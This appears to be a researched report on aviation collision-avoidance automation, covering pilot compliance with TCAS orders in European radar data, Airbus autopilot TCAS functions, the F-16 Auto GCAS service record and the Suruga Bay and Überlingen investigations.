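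The analysts found 1,256 first RAs in 1,084 encounters, or roughly one for every 7,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year receives one about every ten years. In 84% of the encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an order.

Michalski and Drozdowski left out RAs that lasted less than 8 seconds, because a pilot may not have time to respond to them. Of the 1,176 that remained, 144 only told the pilot to avoid certain vertical speeds. The transponder message does not include those speeds, so the analysts could not assess the response.

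### Two ways to score a response

The first scoring method, Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the RA with fixed limits. In *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (2020), Drozdowski gives the limits for an order to climb, which normally requires 1,500 to 2,000 ft per minute. A climb of 1,200 to 2,200 ft per minute counts as correct, a slower climb as too weak and a faster one as excessive. If the aircraft is descending, the response counts as opposite.

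| First order (Method A, 8 seconds) | Number | Correct | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 57% | 18% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 65% | 6% | 4% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 353 | 42% | 12% | 41% | 6% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 406 | 44% | 10% | 42% | 4% |
| All assessed, including 3 orders to maintain speed | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 4% |

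These figures alarmed the industry. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the controllers' federation IFATCA and the pilots' federation IFALPA told their members that 34% "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction". The federations probably misread the figure, because Method A doesn't account for what the aircraft was doing when the order came.

More than 90% of the opposite responses were to level-off orders. Aircraft that received such an order in a climb were climbing at just over 2,100 ft per minute on average. Suppose that a pilot responds exactly as TCAS expects, waiting 5 seconds and then accelerating at 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by 483 ft per minute every second. Eight seconds after the order, the aircraft is still climbing at

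2,100 − 3 × 483 ≈ 650 ft per minute

It levels off about 1.3 seconds later. Method A would mark this pilot down, probably for flying the opposite way.

Experts raised this objection after the first edition, and EUROCONTROL added Method B. This method compares a pilot's response with the one TCAS expects, allowing 300 ft per minute for errors in the data. The pilot in the example would pass with any climb rate below about 950 ft per minute. A response counts as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction since the order.

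| First order (Method B, 8 seconds) | Correct | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 65% | 24% | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 61% | 32% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| All 1,029 orders | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

The opposite responses fall from 348 to 10. Method B is the fairer measure of what pilots did, and Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses. After 12 seconds, the two methods give nearly the same share of correct responses (55% and 54%) but very different shares of opposite responses (17% and 1%).

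Radar also limits the precision of both methods. The ground system updates each aircraft's track every 4 seconds, so an RA may have begun up to 4 seconds before the radar registered it, in which case the pilot had more time to respond than the analysts counted. Smoothing in the same system can make a change in vertical speed appear later than it happened, which makes the pilot's response look slower than it was.

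Some pilots who received a level-off order responded very late. Michalski and Drozdowski illustrate one case in which the aircraft levelled off more than 20 seconds after the order and passed the other aircraft with 952 ft of vertical separation. They mention a common belief that pilots often wait to level off until they reach their cleared altitude. A pilot who does this is following the controller's clearance and ignoring TCAS. This is harmless when the clearance is right, but TCAS is there for the occasions when the clearance is wrong.

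### Orders to climb or descend

The low compliance with climb and descend orders is harder to explain away. Even by Method B, only about a third of pilots were flying them correctly at 8 seconds. The share was no higher at 12 seconds, when it was 21% for climbs and 31% for descents by both methods. Of the 35 pilots who had not responded to a climb order at 8 seconds, 20 still had not responded at 12 seconds and 2 were manoeuvring the wrong way. For the other 13, the order had ended.

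Of the 270 aircraft, 151 were already climbing when told to climb, or descending when told to descend. The order did not require them to reverse direction, yet only 38% of their pilots complied fully. Compliance was worst in level flight, where the pilot only had to fly the standard manoeuvre. Of the 38 pilots flying level, 2 responded correctly and 24 did not respond at all.

The 144 RAs that the analysts could not assess usually require no change, so leaving them out understates how often pilots comply. If pilots complied with all 144, the share of correct responses would rise from 38% to 45% by Method A and from 55% to 60% by Method B. The results for climbs and descents would stay the same.

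TCAS changed its first order in 169 cases, usually to a weaker one. In 29 cases it ordered a new climb or descent, strengthened the order or reversed it. Pilots followed only 9 of these 29 orders correctly by Method A, although such an order often means the first one is failing.

Airline crews did better than others. By Method B, they flew 59% of their orders correctly, compared with 40% for business aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski saw no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing crews.

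On some flights, TCAS could not give an order. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 1.4% had no working TCAS, and another 0.6% had it set to give only traffic advisories (TAs). Michalski and Drozdowski attribute the TA-only settings mostly to crews selecting the wrong mode.

### Whether safety suffered

Michalski and Drozdowski say their data cannot directly show whether poor responses reduced safety. That would require knowing how close each pair of aircraft would have come without TCAS. They did measure the vertical distance at closest approach in encounters where the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 ft vertically. They excluded excessive responses and RAs that changed.

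| Response (Method B) | Climb orders: average vertical distance | Descend orders: average vertical distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 625 ft (2 cases) | 393 ft (5 cases) |
| Too weak | no cases | 336 ft (3 cases) |
| No response | 297 ft (17 cases) | 250 ft (9 cases) |
| Opposite | 129 ft (1 case) | 69 ft (1 case) |

The distances fall in the expected order, but there are only 38 cases. Pilots did not respond in 26 of them (68%), compared with about a quarter of all climb and descend orders. This is partly a selection effect, since an aircraft that does not manoeuvre is more likely to pass within 1,000 ft of the other. The high rate also fits the American radar data that Londner and Moss used in their simulations, in which pilots were least likely to follow orders when it mattered most.

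The pattern does not hold for level-off orders. By Method A, aircraft told to level off from a climb passed 872 ft apart on average after an opposite response and 615 ft apart after a correct one. Most of the aircraft were going to level off 1,000 ft apart anyway, and a late response left them close to that distance, so disobedience did not make these encounters safer.

### Other measurements

By Method B, 31% of pilots in Europe complied fully with orders to climb or descend, and another 39% moved in the right direction but too weakly. Londner and Moss's American figure of 66% is close to the European total of 70% if it includes any movement in the right direction, but if it includes only full compliance, European pilots did much worse.

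Airlines could settle some of these doubts with their own flight recorders, which hold more precise data than ground radar. IATA and EUROCONTROL advise them to use these data to compare the response to every RA with the expected one, and to discuss it with the crew, whose explanation radar cannot supply. But Michalski and Drozdowski report that airborne data are not generally available, for logistic, commercial and legal reasons, so there is no comparable industry-wide rate from flight recorders.

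### What crews say

EUROCONTROL had already asked pilots why they failed to comply, which the radar study did not examine. Its voluntary survey covered the five years to 2017 and drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries. The survey put the share of RAs that pilots did not follow at about 11%. Earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 35%, according to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the results.

In the radar study, 45% of responses were incorrect even by Method B, which seems to contradict the survey. However, most of those pilots moved the right way but too slowly, and may well have believed they had obeyed. Only 10% did nothing or moved the wrong way, which is close to the survey's 11%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the survey relied on volunteers' memories and included short RAs that the radar study left out.

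The most common reason for not following an order, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. Another 15% of the orders ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% of cases the aircraft was too near the ground. The survey's analysts judged that about 38% of all these cases had a legitimate reason, such as terrain, a more urgent warning or a false RA, but they did not count seeing the other aircraft as one. IFATCA warns pilots not to assume that the aircraft they see is the one on the TCAS display.

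Visual contact probably explains less of the radar data than of the survey refusals. About 46% of the refusals in the survey happened below 3,000 ft, but only 27 of the 1,029 orders scored by Method B were given that low. Above 29,000 ft, where aircraft close faster and are harder to see in time, pilots correctly followed only about one in six climb and descend orders, as scored by Method A.

The survey summary gives no separate percentage for startle, but its training results suggest that surprise matters. Pilots who had practised without knowing that an RA was coming tended to react better in real encounters, so IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend introducing the exercise as a surprise where possible. Training also concentrates on the common orders, and pilots practised those that cross the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time. Only about 5% of pilots involved in a refusal had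 received no RA training in the previous five years.

The summary gives no share for conflicting controller instructions either. IFATCA calls them the biggest concern for controllers, who may not know that an aircraft has received an RA until the pilot tells them. It asks pilots to report the RA as soon as possible and controllers to give that aircraft no further instructions.

### Letting the autopilot fly the order

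On most airliners, the pilot must disconnect the autopilot and fly an RA by hand. After the Überlingen collision, Airbus developed the AP/FD TCAS function, which lets the autopilot fly the RA. According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), the function is meant to avoid excessive or incorrect crew reactions.

*Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an article in the Airbus magazine Safety First, explains the steps. A TA arms the function, and the cockpit display shows that it is ready. If an RA follows, the autopilot changes the vertical speed to the ordered value plus 200 ft per minute, or to zero for a level-off. When the conflict is over, the autopilot starts back toward the selected altitude at 1,000 ft per minute, and the pilot chooses how to continue.

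If the autopilot is off, the pilot still flies the manoeuvre by hand, guided by the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show how to move the controls. According to Botargues's *Airbus AP/FD TCAS Mode*, the bars reappear automatically if the crew has switched them off.

The function gives TCAS direct control of the aircraft, as Auto GCAS has, but the crew can disconnect the autopilot at any time to fly the RA manually or reject the manoeuvre. IATA and EUROCONTROL require the crew to fly the RA manually if the autopilot does not hold the ordered vertical speed. TCAS still withholds its usual orders near the ground.

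The autopilot is not much quicker than the pilot TCAS assumes. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* states that the manoeuvre begins within 3 to 5 seconds, at 0.15 to 0.25 g. In the head-on encounter at cruising height, these figures give a gain of roughly 770 to 860 ft in 35 seconds, compared with about 710 ft for the standard pilot. Much of the difference comes from the extra 200 ft per minute. As in the simulations, the autopilot's larger benefit is its consistency.

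All A350s and A380s have the function. Airbus has installed it by default on A330s since April 2012 and on the A320 family since February 2017, but it is not available for the A340. In September 2021, it was active on only 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family. Some of the others had the necessary equipment and only needed the function to be activated.

Airlines with mixed fleets must train crews in both procedures. When a TA sounds, the pilot checks the display to see whether to leave the autopilot on or prepare to disconnect it. Safety First does not present this as a problem, but the check adds a decision just before an emergency, and a pilot who expects the wrong procedure could lose time.

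The main evidence from service is an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, in which crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. The article does not give the number of RAs, but there would have been about 145 if the flights averaged eight hours and RAs were as frequent as in the European data. The 91% figure shows that crews accept the function, but not how accurately the autopilot flew the orders or what happened in the other 9% of RAs. The result is still encouraging, because a pilot's hesitation no longer prevents the manoeuvre and refusing the order takes a deliberate action.

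The European radar data cannot confirm the benefit, because the samples are small and the analysts did not separate aircraft with the function from those without it. By Method B, A320-family crews flew 29% of 76 climb and descend orders correctly, compared with 36% of 39 for Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 crews.

### Preventing unnecessary orders

Airbus's other function, TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP), is designed to make the RA unnecessary when an aircraft is about to level off 1,000 ft from another but is still climbing or descending quickly. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that two types of such encounter produce more than half of all RAs in Europe, and that in 2003 French accident investigators asked Airbus to address the problem.

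A TA triggers TCAP if the autopilot or flight director is on and the aircraft is approaching its selected altitude and is close enough to it (Nelson, *AP/FD TCAS and TCAP*, Airbus slides, 2013). The flight computers then begin to level off earlier and more gently, without any action by the crew. If the levelling-off has already begun, they reduce the vertical speed further.

At cruising heights, TCAP has 13 seconds between the TA and the RA to reduce the aircraft's vertical speed. The airliner in the earlier example would avoid the RA by reducing its climb rate from 3,000 to 1,700 ft per minute in that time, which requires an acceleration of only about 0.05 g.

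All A350s have TCAP, as do A380s delivered since July 2013 and A320-family aircraft built since early 2021. Airbus has fitted it to A330s with Rolls-Royce engines since February 2016 and to all A330s since October 2017. Airlines can add it to many older aircraft.

Nelson shows that TCAP reduces RAs, mainly the "adjust vertical speed" orders that version 7.1 replaced with "level off". The benefit should be larger in Europe than in the United States, where most RAs involve aircraft that correctly pass 500 ft apart vertically and are not about to level off. There appear to be no public figures for how many RAs TCAP has prevented in service. TCAP cannot help when an aircraft is cleared to the wrong altitude, because it only changes how the aircraft approaches the altitude the crew selected.

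## Service record: what Auto GCAS has saved and what it has missed

Outsiders can use radar records to check how pilots respond to TCAS, but Auto GCAS leaves no comparable record. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin publish little more than a count of the aircraft and pilots saved. Evidence about the crashes that Auto GCAS did not prevent has to come from accident investigations.

### Counting the saves

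The two most quoted counts of Auto GCAS saves differ by one. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

The two counts probably come from different dates in the same running total. Air Combat Command reported three confirmed saves by 2016, and *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the Arizona recovery that May as the fourth. In May 2020, Lockheed Martin claimed in a tweet reproduced by Defence Blog that the system had saved 9 F-16s and 10 pilots. Another save followed in July, and *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* (Wetsig) then gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Every count from 2020 on has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one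 of the F-16s had two people aboard.

A third count is larger because it covers another type of aircraft. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Air Force in 2022 credited the technology with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The F-22 has a simpler system, which, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, keeps the automatic recovery but replaces the terrain scan with a preset altitude. The three F-22s are therefore evidence that automatic recovery saves aircraft, but not that the F-16 software calculates the last safe moment correctly.

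The public count of F-16 saves seems to have stopped rising in 2022. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes a Lockheed Martin executive who still gave it as "at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16 aircraft" in December 2026. Between September 2014 and July 2020, the system saved about 1.7 aircraft a year. At that rate, four more years would bring about seven saves, and the chance of none would be roughly one in a thousand. Either pilots now fly the F-16 differently or, more likely, nobody has updated the public figure.

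### What would have happened otherwise

Investigators confirm a save only if they judge that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes how the Air Force Safety Center judged the cases of two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness in hard turns in 2020. In January, a pilot blacked out at 15,800 ft and Auto GCAS engaged about 2,600 ft above the ground. In July, another blacked out at 17,000 ft and the system engaged at about 4,000 ft. Both woke during the fly-up and helped pull the aircraft out of the dive. The Safety Center credited the system because the pilots' actions alone would have come too late.

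A pilot can survive a blackout without Auto GCAS activating. The Safety Center recorded eight blackouts in the 2020 fiscal year, across several types of aircraft, and nobody was hurt. Auto GCAS activated in only two. In the other six, the pilot woke in time or the aircraft was not heading for the ground.

Saves of conscious pilots are harder to judge, and they may be the majority. According to the Air Force, the most common cause of the dives that triggered a recovery was spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose track of which way is up. A disoriented pilot might still have noticed the ground and recovered without the system. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the designers set the system to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. Few pilots who had not already begun to recover could have recognised the danger and acted in that time, so the late trigger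 makes the count of saves more credible.

The first save, in November 2014, is less clear. The pilot was making a steep strafing attack when Auto GCAS took over, and he then pulled 7 g himself, more than the automatic 5 g. The magazine says in one passage that the aircraft recovered just over 500 ft above the ground, and in another that it recovered at 1,680 ft, roughly 1,300 ft higher than the system would have managed alone. If 1,680 ft is right, a 7 g recovery could have started about two seconds later, at a descent rate of 800 ft per second, and still cleared the ground. Counting this as a save assumes that the pilot would not have reacted in those two seconds without the fly-up, which is plausible for someone concentrating on a target, but no recording can prove it.

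Auto GCAS has probably prevented fewer deaths than the 13 pilots it is credited with saving, because some of them might have survived a crash. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012), an Air Force article, counts 34 F-16 crashes of this type between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. At that ratio, 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people. The ratio is too low for unconscious pilots, who cannot eject, so the true figure probably lies between that estimate and 13.

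### Whether crashes have fallen

The 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004 amount to about 2.6 a year. At that rate, the Air Force would have lost about 15 F-16s to this cause between September 2014 and July 2020. More than 600 F-16s had Auto GCAS by 2016, and over 300 older ones did not, so about two-thirds of the fleet was equipped. If the crashes had been spread evenly across the fleet, the equipped aircraft would have had about ten of them, which equals the number of confirmed saves by July 2020.

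The match is encouraging but may be a coincidence. The Air Force had more F-16s in the 1990s and almost certainly flew them for more hours. If hours had halved since then, the expected number of crashes would be five, half the number of saves. Some of the saved pilots might have recovered unaided, or pilots might have begun to take more risks because they had the system. The difference could also be due to chance, since ten or more events occur about 3% of the time when five are expected.

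Comparing ground collisions per flight hour in F-16s with and without Auto GCAS would largely show how much the system helps, but no public data series appears to give hours and collisions separately for the two groups. Without one, a fall in the number of crashes can't be credited entirely to the system, since training, missions and fleet size changed too.

Two comparisons do favour the system. Amy Burns, who managed the laboratory's programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. If the rate has now fallen, better warnings are unlikely to be the reason. Aircraft without automatic recovery have also continued to crash. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) describes a series of fatal F/A-18 crashes from 2010 to 2016 and the loss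 of a Navy EA-18G near Mount Rainier in October 2024, which killed both crew members. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the laboratory, told Wetsig that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the newer F-16s. This may be right, but the claim comes from the organisation that developed the system.

In 2012 the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. By published counts, it had saved 12 F-16s within eight years, so that forecast was probably too low. The laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Twelve saves are too few to confirm this. A system that prevented only 78% of crashes would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, and one confirmed failure would lower the observed rate to 92%.

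### Crashes the system did not prevent

On 4 April 2018 a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, died in an F-16CM crash during practice in Nevada. The Air Force had been fitting Auto GCAS to newer F-16s like this one since 2014, so the crash is an obvious candidate for one the system missed.

The pilot was flying the second half of a loop, descending from inverted flight. Air Force Times' *Thunderbirds pilot killed in crash lost consciousness in high-G maneuver* (2018) reports that the load on his body went quickly from −2.06 g to 8.56 g and that he was then completely incapacitated for five seconds. He began to recover about a second before the aircraft hit the ground with its nose 57° down. Investigators quoted in Pahrump Valley Times' *Air Force Thunderbirds pilot blacked out before fatal crash in Nevada* said no safe recovery was possible at that dive angle below 2,300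 ft. The aircraft was already below that height when he began to recover, because falling 2,300 ft in the last second would have required a descent at about twice the speed of sound. The last safe moment therefore passed while he was unconscious, which is the situation Auto GCAS was built for.

U.S. Air Force investigators attributed the crash to the pilot's loss of consciousness. They named two contributing factors, his reduced tolerance of high g after negative g and the reduced effect of his straining technique. These findings do not establish whether Auto GCAS was installed, switched off, inhibited or faulty. It may have been switched off because display pilots deliberately fly at the ground, but this is a guess. Until the system's state is known, the crash cannot be counted as a failure of the software or as evidence that it would have worked.

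The Michigan crash of 8 December 2020 is easier to classify, because the Air National Guard F-16C almost certainly did not have Auto GCAS. The death therefore occurred during the delay in installing the system and was not a failure of it. The aircraft's tail number, 86-0317, shows that it was ordered in 1986, which makes it older than the F-16 versions that received Auto GCAS first. Those older F-16s have analogue flight controls and need extra processor cards for the system. Lockheed Martin had expected to start equipping them in 2020, but by 2021 the Air Force had moved the date to early 2022.

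Even so, Auto GCAS might not have saved that pilot. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) describes a night flight on which the aircraft stopped tracking navigation satellites shortly after take-off. The pilot began to realign the inertial navigation system in flight, entered cloud wearing night vision goggles, and lost sight of his wingman. The aircraft then went through extreme attitudes, at times pointing straight down or rolling to 135°, and reached about 600 knots. The board blamed spatial disorientation, with the pilot's fixation and the degraded satellite tracking as contributing factors.

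Auto GCAS uses the same satellite and inertial data and stays inactive without them. It would probably have been unavailable during a realignment, when the pilot was most likely to need it.

Two other F-16 losses followed a similar pattern. Air Force Times' *Electrical brownout led to F-16 crash in Germany last year* (2020) describes an aircraft from Spangdahlem that partly lost electrical power about 13 seconds after take-off in October 2019. The head-up display went blank, several navigation and safety systems failed one after another, and the pilot, left without those instruments in poor weather, ejected. Auto GCAS had saved a pilot of the same squadron over the Mediterranean a few years earlier, so this aircraft probably had the system too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* describes an F-16 whose combined satellite and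 inertial unit failed. Its backup attitude indicator also malfunctioned, and the pilot became disoriented in low visibility. Investigators suspected a power failure but could not confirm it because the flight recorder was lost.

Neither case involved a working aircraft flown into the ground, so neither directly contradicts the 98% claim. But they show why the proportion of flights on which Auto GCAS works can overstate its protection. Suppose, hypothetically, that navigation data fail on one flight in a thousand, and that pilots are 50 times as likely to become dangerously disoriented on those flights. The system would then work on 99.9% of flights but be unavailable on about 5% of the dangerous ones.

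In December 2014, an F-16 pilot died in the Middle East after becoming disoriented on a landing approach. A colleague who had been saved by Auto GCAS wrote that installing the system earlier might have prevented the accident. But if the landing gear was already down, the landing inhibit would have stopped the system from acting. None of these crashes was attributed to a fly-up that came too late, but this is weak evidence about late triggers, because in most of these cases the system was missing, lacked data or was in an unknown state.

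### Trust and behaviour in the squadrons

The record also depends on whether pilots accept the system. Mark Skoog, who managed the project for NASA, recalled that fighter pilots once resisted the technology, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. By 2016, the squadron in the Arizona incident briefed its pilots on the system and had added a checklist item to confirm that it was on, Edwards Air Force Base reports.

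A checklist doesn't show how often pilots actually switch the system off for a particular exercise or choose the setting with less protection. The saves suggest that disoriented pilots usually let the fly-up finish, although a pilot who believes the aircraft is upright has a reason to fight it. But a list of saves leaves out any pilot who overrode the fly-up and died.

Lyons and colleagues warned of the opposite danger, that pilots could come to rely on the system and take more risks. The number of saves is a poor guide to this, since more risk-taking would raise it. A better test would compare how low and how steeply the same squadrons flew before and after installation, using recorded flights and Auto GCAS switch positions.

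### Other fighters

The F-35 received Auto GCAS seven years ahead of schedule, according to Asia Times. By July 2020, 92% of the F-35As in the Air Force and Air National Guard had the software, but there had been no saves. The Air Force's 2022 count also included no F-35 saves. The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of a fleet of more than 3,200 aircraft. On the F-16, the system is "actively being expanded and upgraded", according to Teichmann (2026) in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

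The US Navy moved more slowly. In 2018, after a congressional committee called for the system, Captain David Kindley's superiors told him to pursue it for the Super Hornet, whose programme he managed. He told Defense Daily that installation would not be difficult but testing could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". The Navy did not ask industry for a software solution until November 2025. In its 2026 budget request, it acknowledged that Auto GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 crashes over the previous two decades. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the service would begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, the electronic warfare version.

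The Marine Corps had meanwhile developed a related system for its older Hornets, the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS). According to DVIDS's *VX-31 proves life-saving ATAWS ready for legacy Hornets*, it first gives visual and audible warnings, then levels the wings and pulls up if the pilot does not respond. It cannot move the Hornet's manual throttles. Two squadrons tested it in 64 flights between 2023 and 2025, including 16 devoted to nuisance testing, and the Navy planned to introduce it in 2026.

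Lockheed Martin announced in December 2026 that Israel had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s with Auto GCAS. Installation was due to begin soon. A larger and more varied fleet will produce more evidence if its operators publish the failures as well as the rescues.

### The combined ground and air system

Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and Auto GCAS does nothing to prevent them. A fly-up could even cause one. The laboratory therefore developed an air collision system and combined it with Auto GCAS in the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS).

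Avoiding another aircraft takes more than one fixed manoeuvre, so the air collision system selects from nine: seven combinations of roll and pull, one that pushes the nose down, and one that holds the present course and locks out the pilot's controls until the danger has passed. The aircraft continually exchange data, and their computers jointly select a pair of manoeuvres. The combined system must also check that escaping another aircraft does not lead into the ground.

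The laboratory flew the combined system successfully in 2017, but the data link it used for the tests was unsuitable for service. Wetsig reports that the system was otherwise ready and needed a fast, encrypted link between aircraft. Work with the United Kingdom on an F-35 version was expected to meet the same obstacle. As late as September 2024, the laboratory described the system without mentioning any use in service (Weber 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). A link between fighters would also not prevent collisions with aircraft that lack it, such as the 2015 collision between an F-16 and a civilian Cessna, which killed the two people in the Cessna.

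### Autoland in Colorado

In late December 2025, Garmin's Autoland took over from two pilots who were still able to fly and landed their Beechcraft King Air safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Autoland is an emergency system for light aircraft that chooses an airport, radios the control tower and lands. It engages when a pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or when someone activates it. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes this flight, the system's first real emergency. The cabin had lost pressure and controllers could not reach the crew. There were no passengers aboard.

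According to the owner, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots had put on their oxygen masks at once and "were prepared to resume manual control" if Autoland malfunctioned. They were conscious and chose to let it keep flying. Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds because no human can act in time, whereas Autoland flew the rest of the flight with two pilots ready to take over.

The landing would probably not count as a save under the Safety Center's standard for the F-16, because the pilots could apparently have landed the aircraft themselves. Their decision not to may still have been sensible, since lack of oxygen can impair judgement before a pilot notices it. A crew that waited until it could no longer fly might not have realized it had reached that point.

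## Accident investigations: conflicting instructions and inhibited orders

Radar records show how often pilots disobey TCAS, but not what a crew was thinking or what harm resulted. Accident investigators can often establish both because they have the cockpit recordings. TCAS relies on its order being the only instruction the crew has to consider, on the other crew not manoeuvring against the order it receives, and on the aircraft being high enough for TCAS to give orders. Investigators in Japan, Germany and the United States have each examined a case in which one of these conditions was not met.

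### Japan, January 2001

On 31 January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747-400 and a DC-10, converged over Suruga Bay with 677 people aboard. A controller who had confused the two flights told the 747 to descend. TCAS then ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. According to SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, the DC-10 crew followed its TCAS order and the 747 crew did not.

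EUROCONTROL's January 2022 bulletin explains that the 747 pilot followed the controller's instruction to descend because he believed the controller had considered the whole traffic situation, including the DC-10, before giving it. The belief was mistaken but reasonable, since controllers are supposed to do this.

The DC-10 pilot disconnected the autopilot, set the engines to idle and started down. Fifteen seconds after the first order, TCAS issued an order to increase the descent rate to 2,500 ft per minute. The crew extended the speed brakes to descend faster, but the 747 was descending too.

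TCAS usually still works if one pilot ignores its order, but not if that pilot flies the opposite way. If both crews obey at the standard 1,500 ft per minute, the vertical gap between them grows by 50 ft a second. If one crew does nothing while the other obeys, it grows by 25 ft a second, which is normally enough. If one crew flies the opposite of its order at the same rate, the gap does not grow.

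The crews avoided a collision only with violent last-second manoeuvres. SKYbrary credits the 747 crew with avoiding the collision and reports 100 injuries aboard their aircraft. Fullbrook (2002), reporting for FlightGlobal, credits the DC-10 pilot and gives the miss distance as 10 m. The investigators' final estimate was 20 to 60 m vertically and 105 to 165 m horizontally.

The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) lists the three recommendations in the investigators' interim report of June 2001. The investigators asked the government to review communications between pilots and controllers, improve controller training, and study how pilots react to collision warnings. None of these recommendations settled which instruction a pilot should follow when two conflict.

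### Überlingen, July 2002

Just over a year after that interim report, the same conflict between instructions led to a collision that killed 71 people. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were both flying level at 36,000 ft near Überlingen in southern Germany, controlled from Zurich. The sequence below follows the official German accident report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

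| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory (TA) |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 ft |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
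| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 2 | A Boeing pilot pushes the control column fully forward |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. In BFU's transcript, the first officer, in a rear seat, remarks "It says 'climb'", and the pilot in the right front seat answers "He is guiding us down". They had already started down on the controller's instruction when the order to climb came, and nobody had given them a clear rule for which to follow.

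The Boeing crew followed the TCAS orders. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, which quotes the official report, records that ten seconds after the second order, their descent rate reached about 2,600 ft per minute. The copilot then urged the captain to "descend" and, two seconds before impact, to "descend hard". The extra descent kept them level with the Tupolev. TCAS could reverse its orders, but the version 7.0 restrictions described earlier prevented it from doing so.

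The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction to descend while the Boeing crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the Tupolev had stayed level, a standard response to TCAS would have taken the Boeing about 740 ft lower in the 36 seconds available. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Tupolev would have followed the controller's instruction down to 35,000 ft and passed about 1,000 ft below the Boeing.

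The controller could not see that his instruction conflicted with the TCAS orders. The Tupolev crew never told him about their order, and the Boeing crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it. By then 13 seconds remained before the collision, hardly enough for him to understand the report, withdraw his instruction and have the Tupolev crew reverse their descent.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU criticised the Swiss control service and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending after a TCAS instruction to climb. The BFU also found the procedures for using TCAS ambiguous, so the rules had partly allowed the crew's mistake.

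### Which instruction takes precedence

Today pilots must follow a resolution advisory (RA) over a controller's instructions unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, but this rule became explicit only after the Überlingen collision. In July 2002, within weeks of the collision, the Japanese investigators asked for international regulations to give TCAS orders priority over controllers' instructions, according to Fullbrook. The UN aviation agency ICAO appears to have added the rule to its operating procedures in November 2003, nearly three years after the Japanese near-collision had shown that it was missing.

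BFU argued that the design had always required such a rule. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, it described TCAS as "a semi-automatic system" in which the only procedure allowed after an RA is to follow it. The two aircraft receive coordinated RAs, so a pilot who rejects one also undermines the other.

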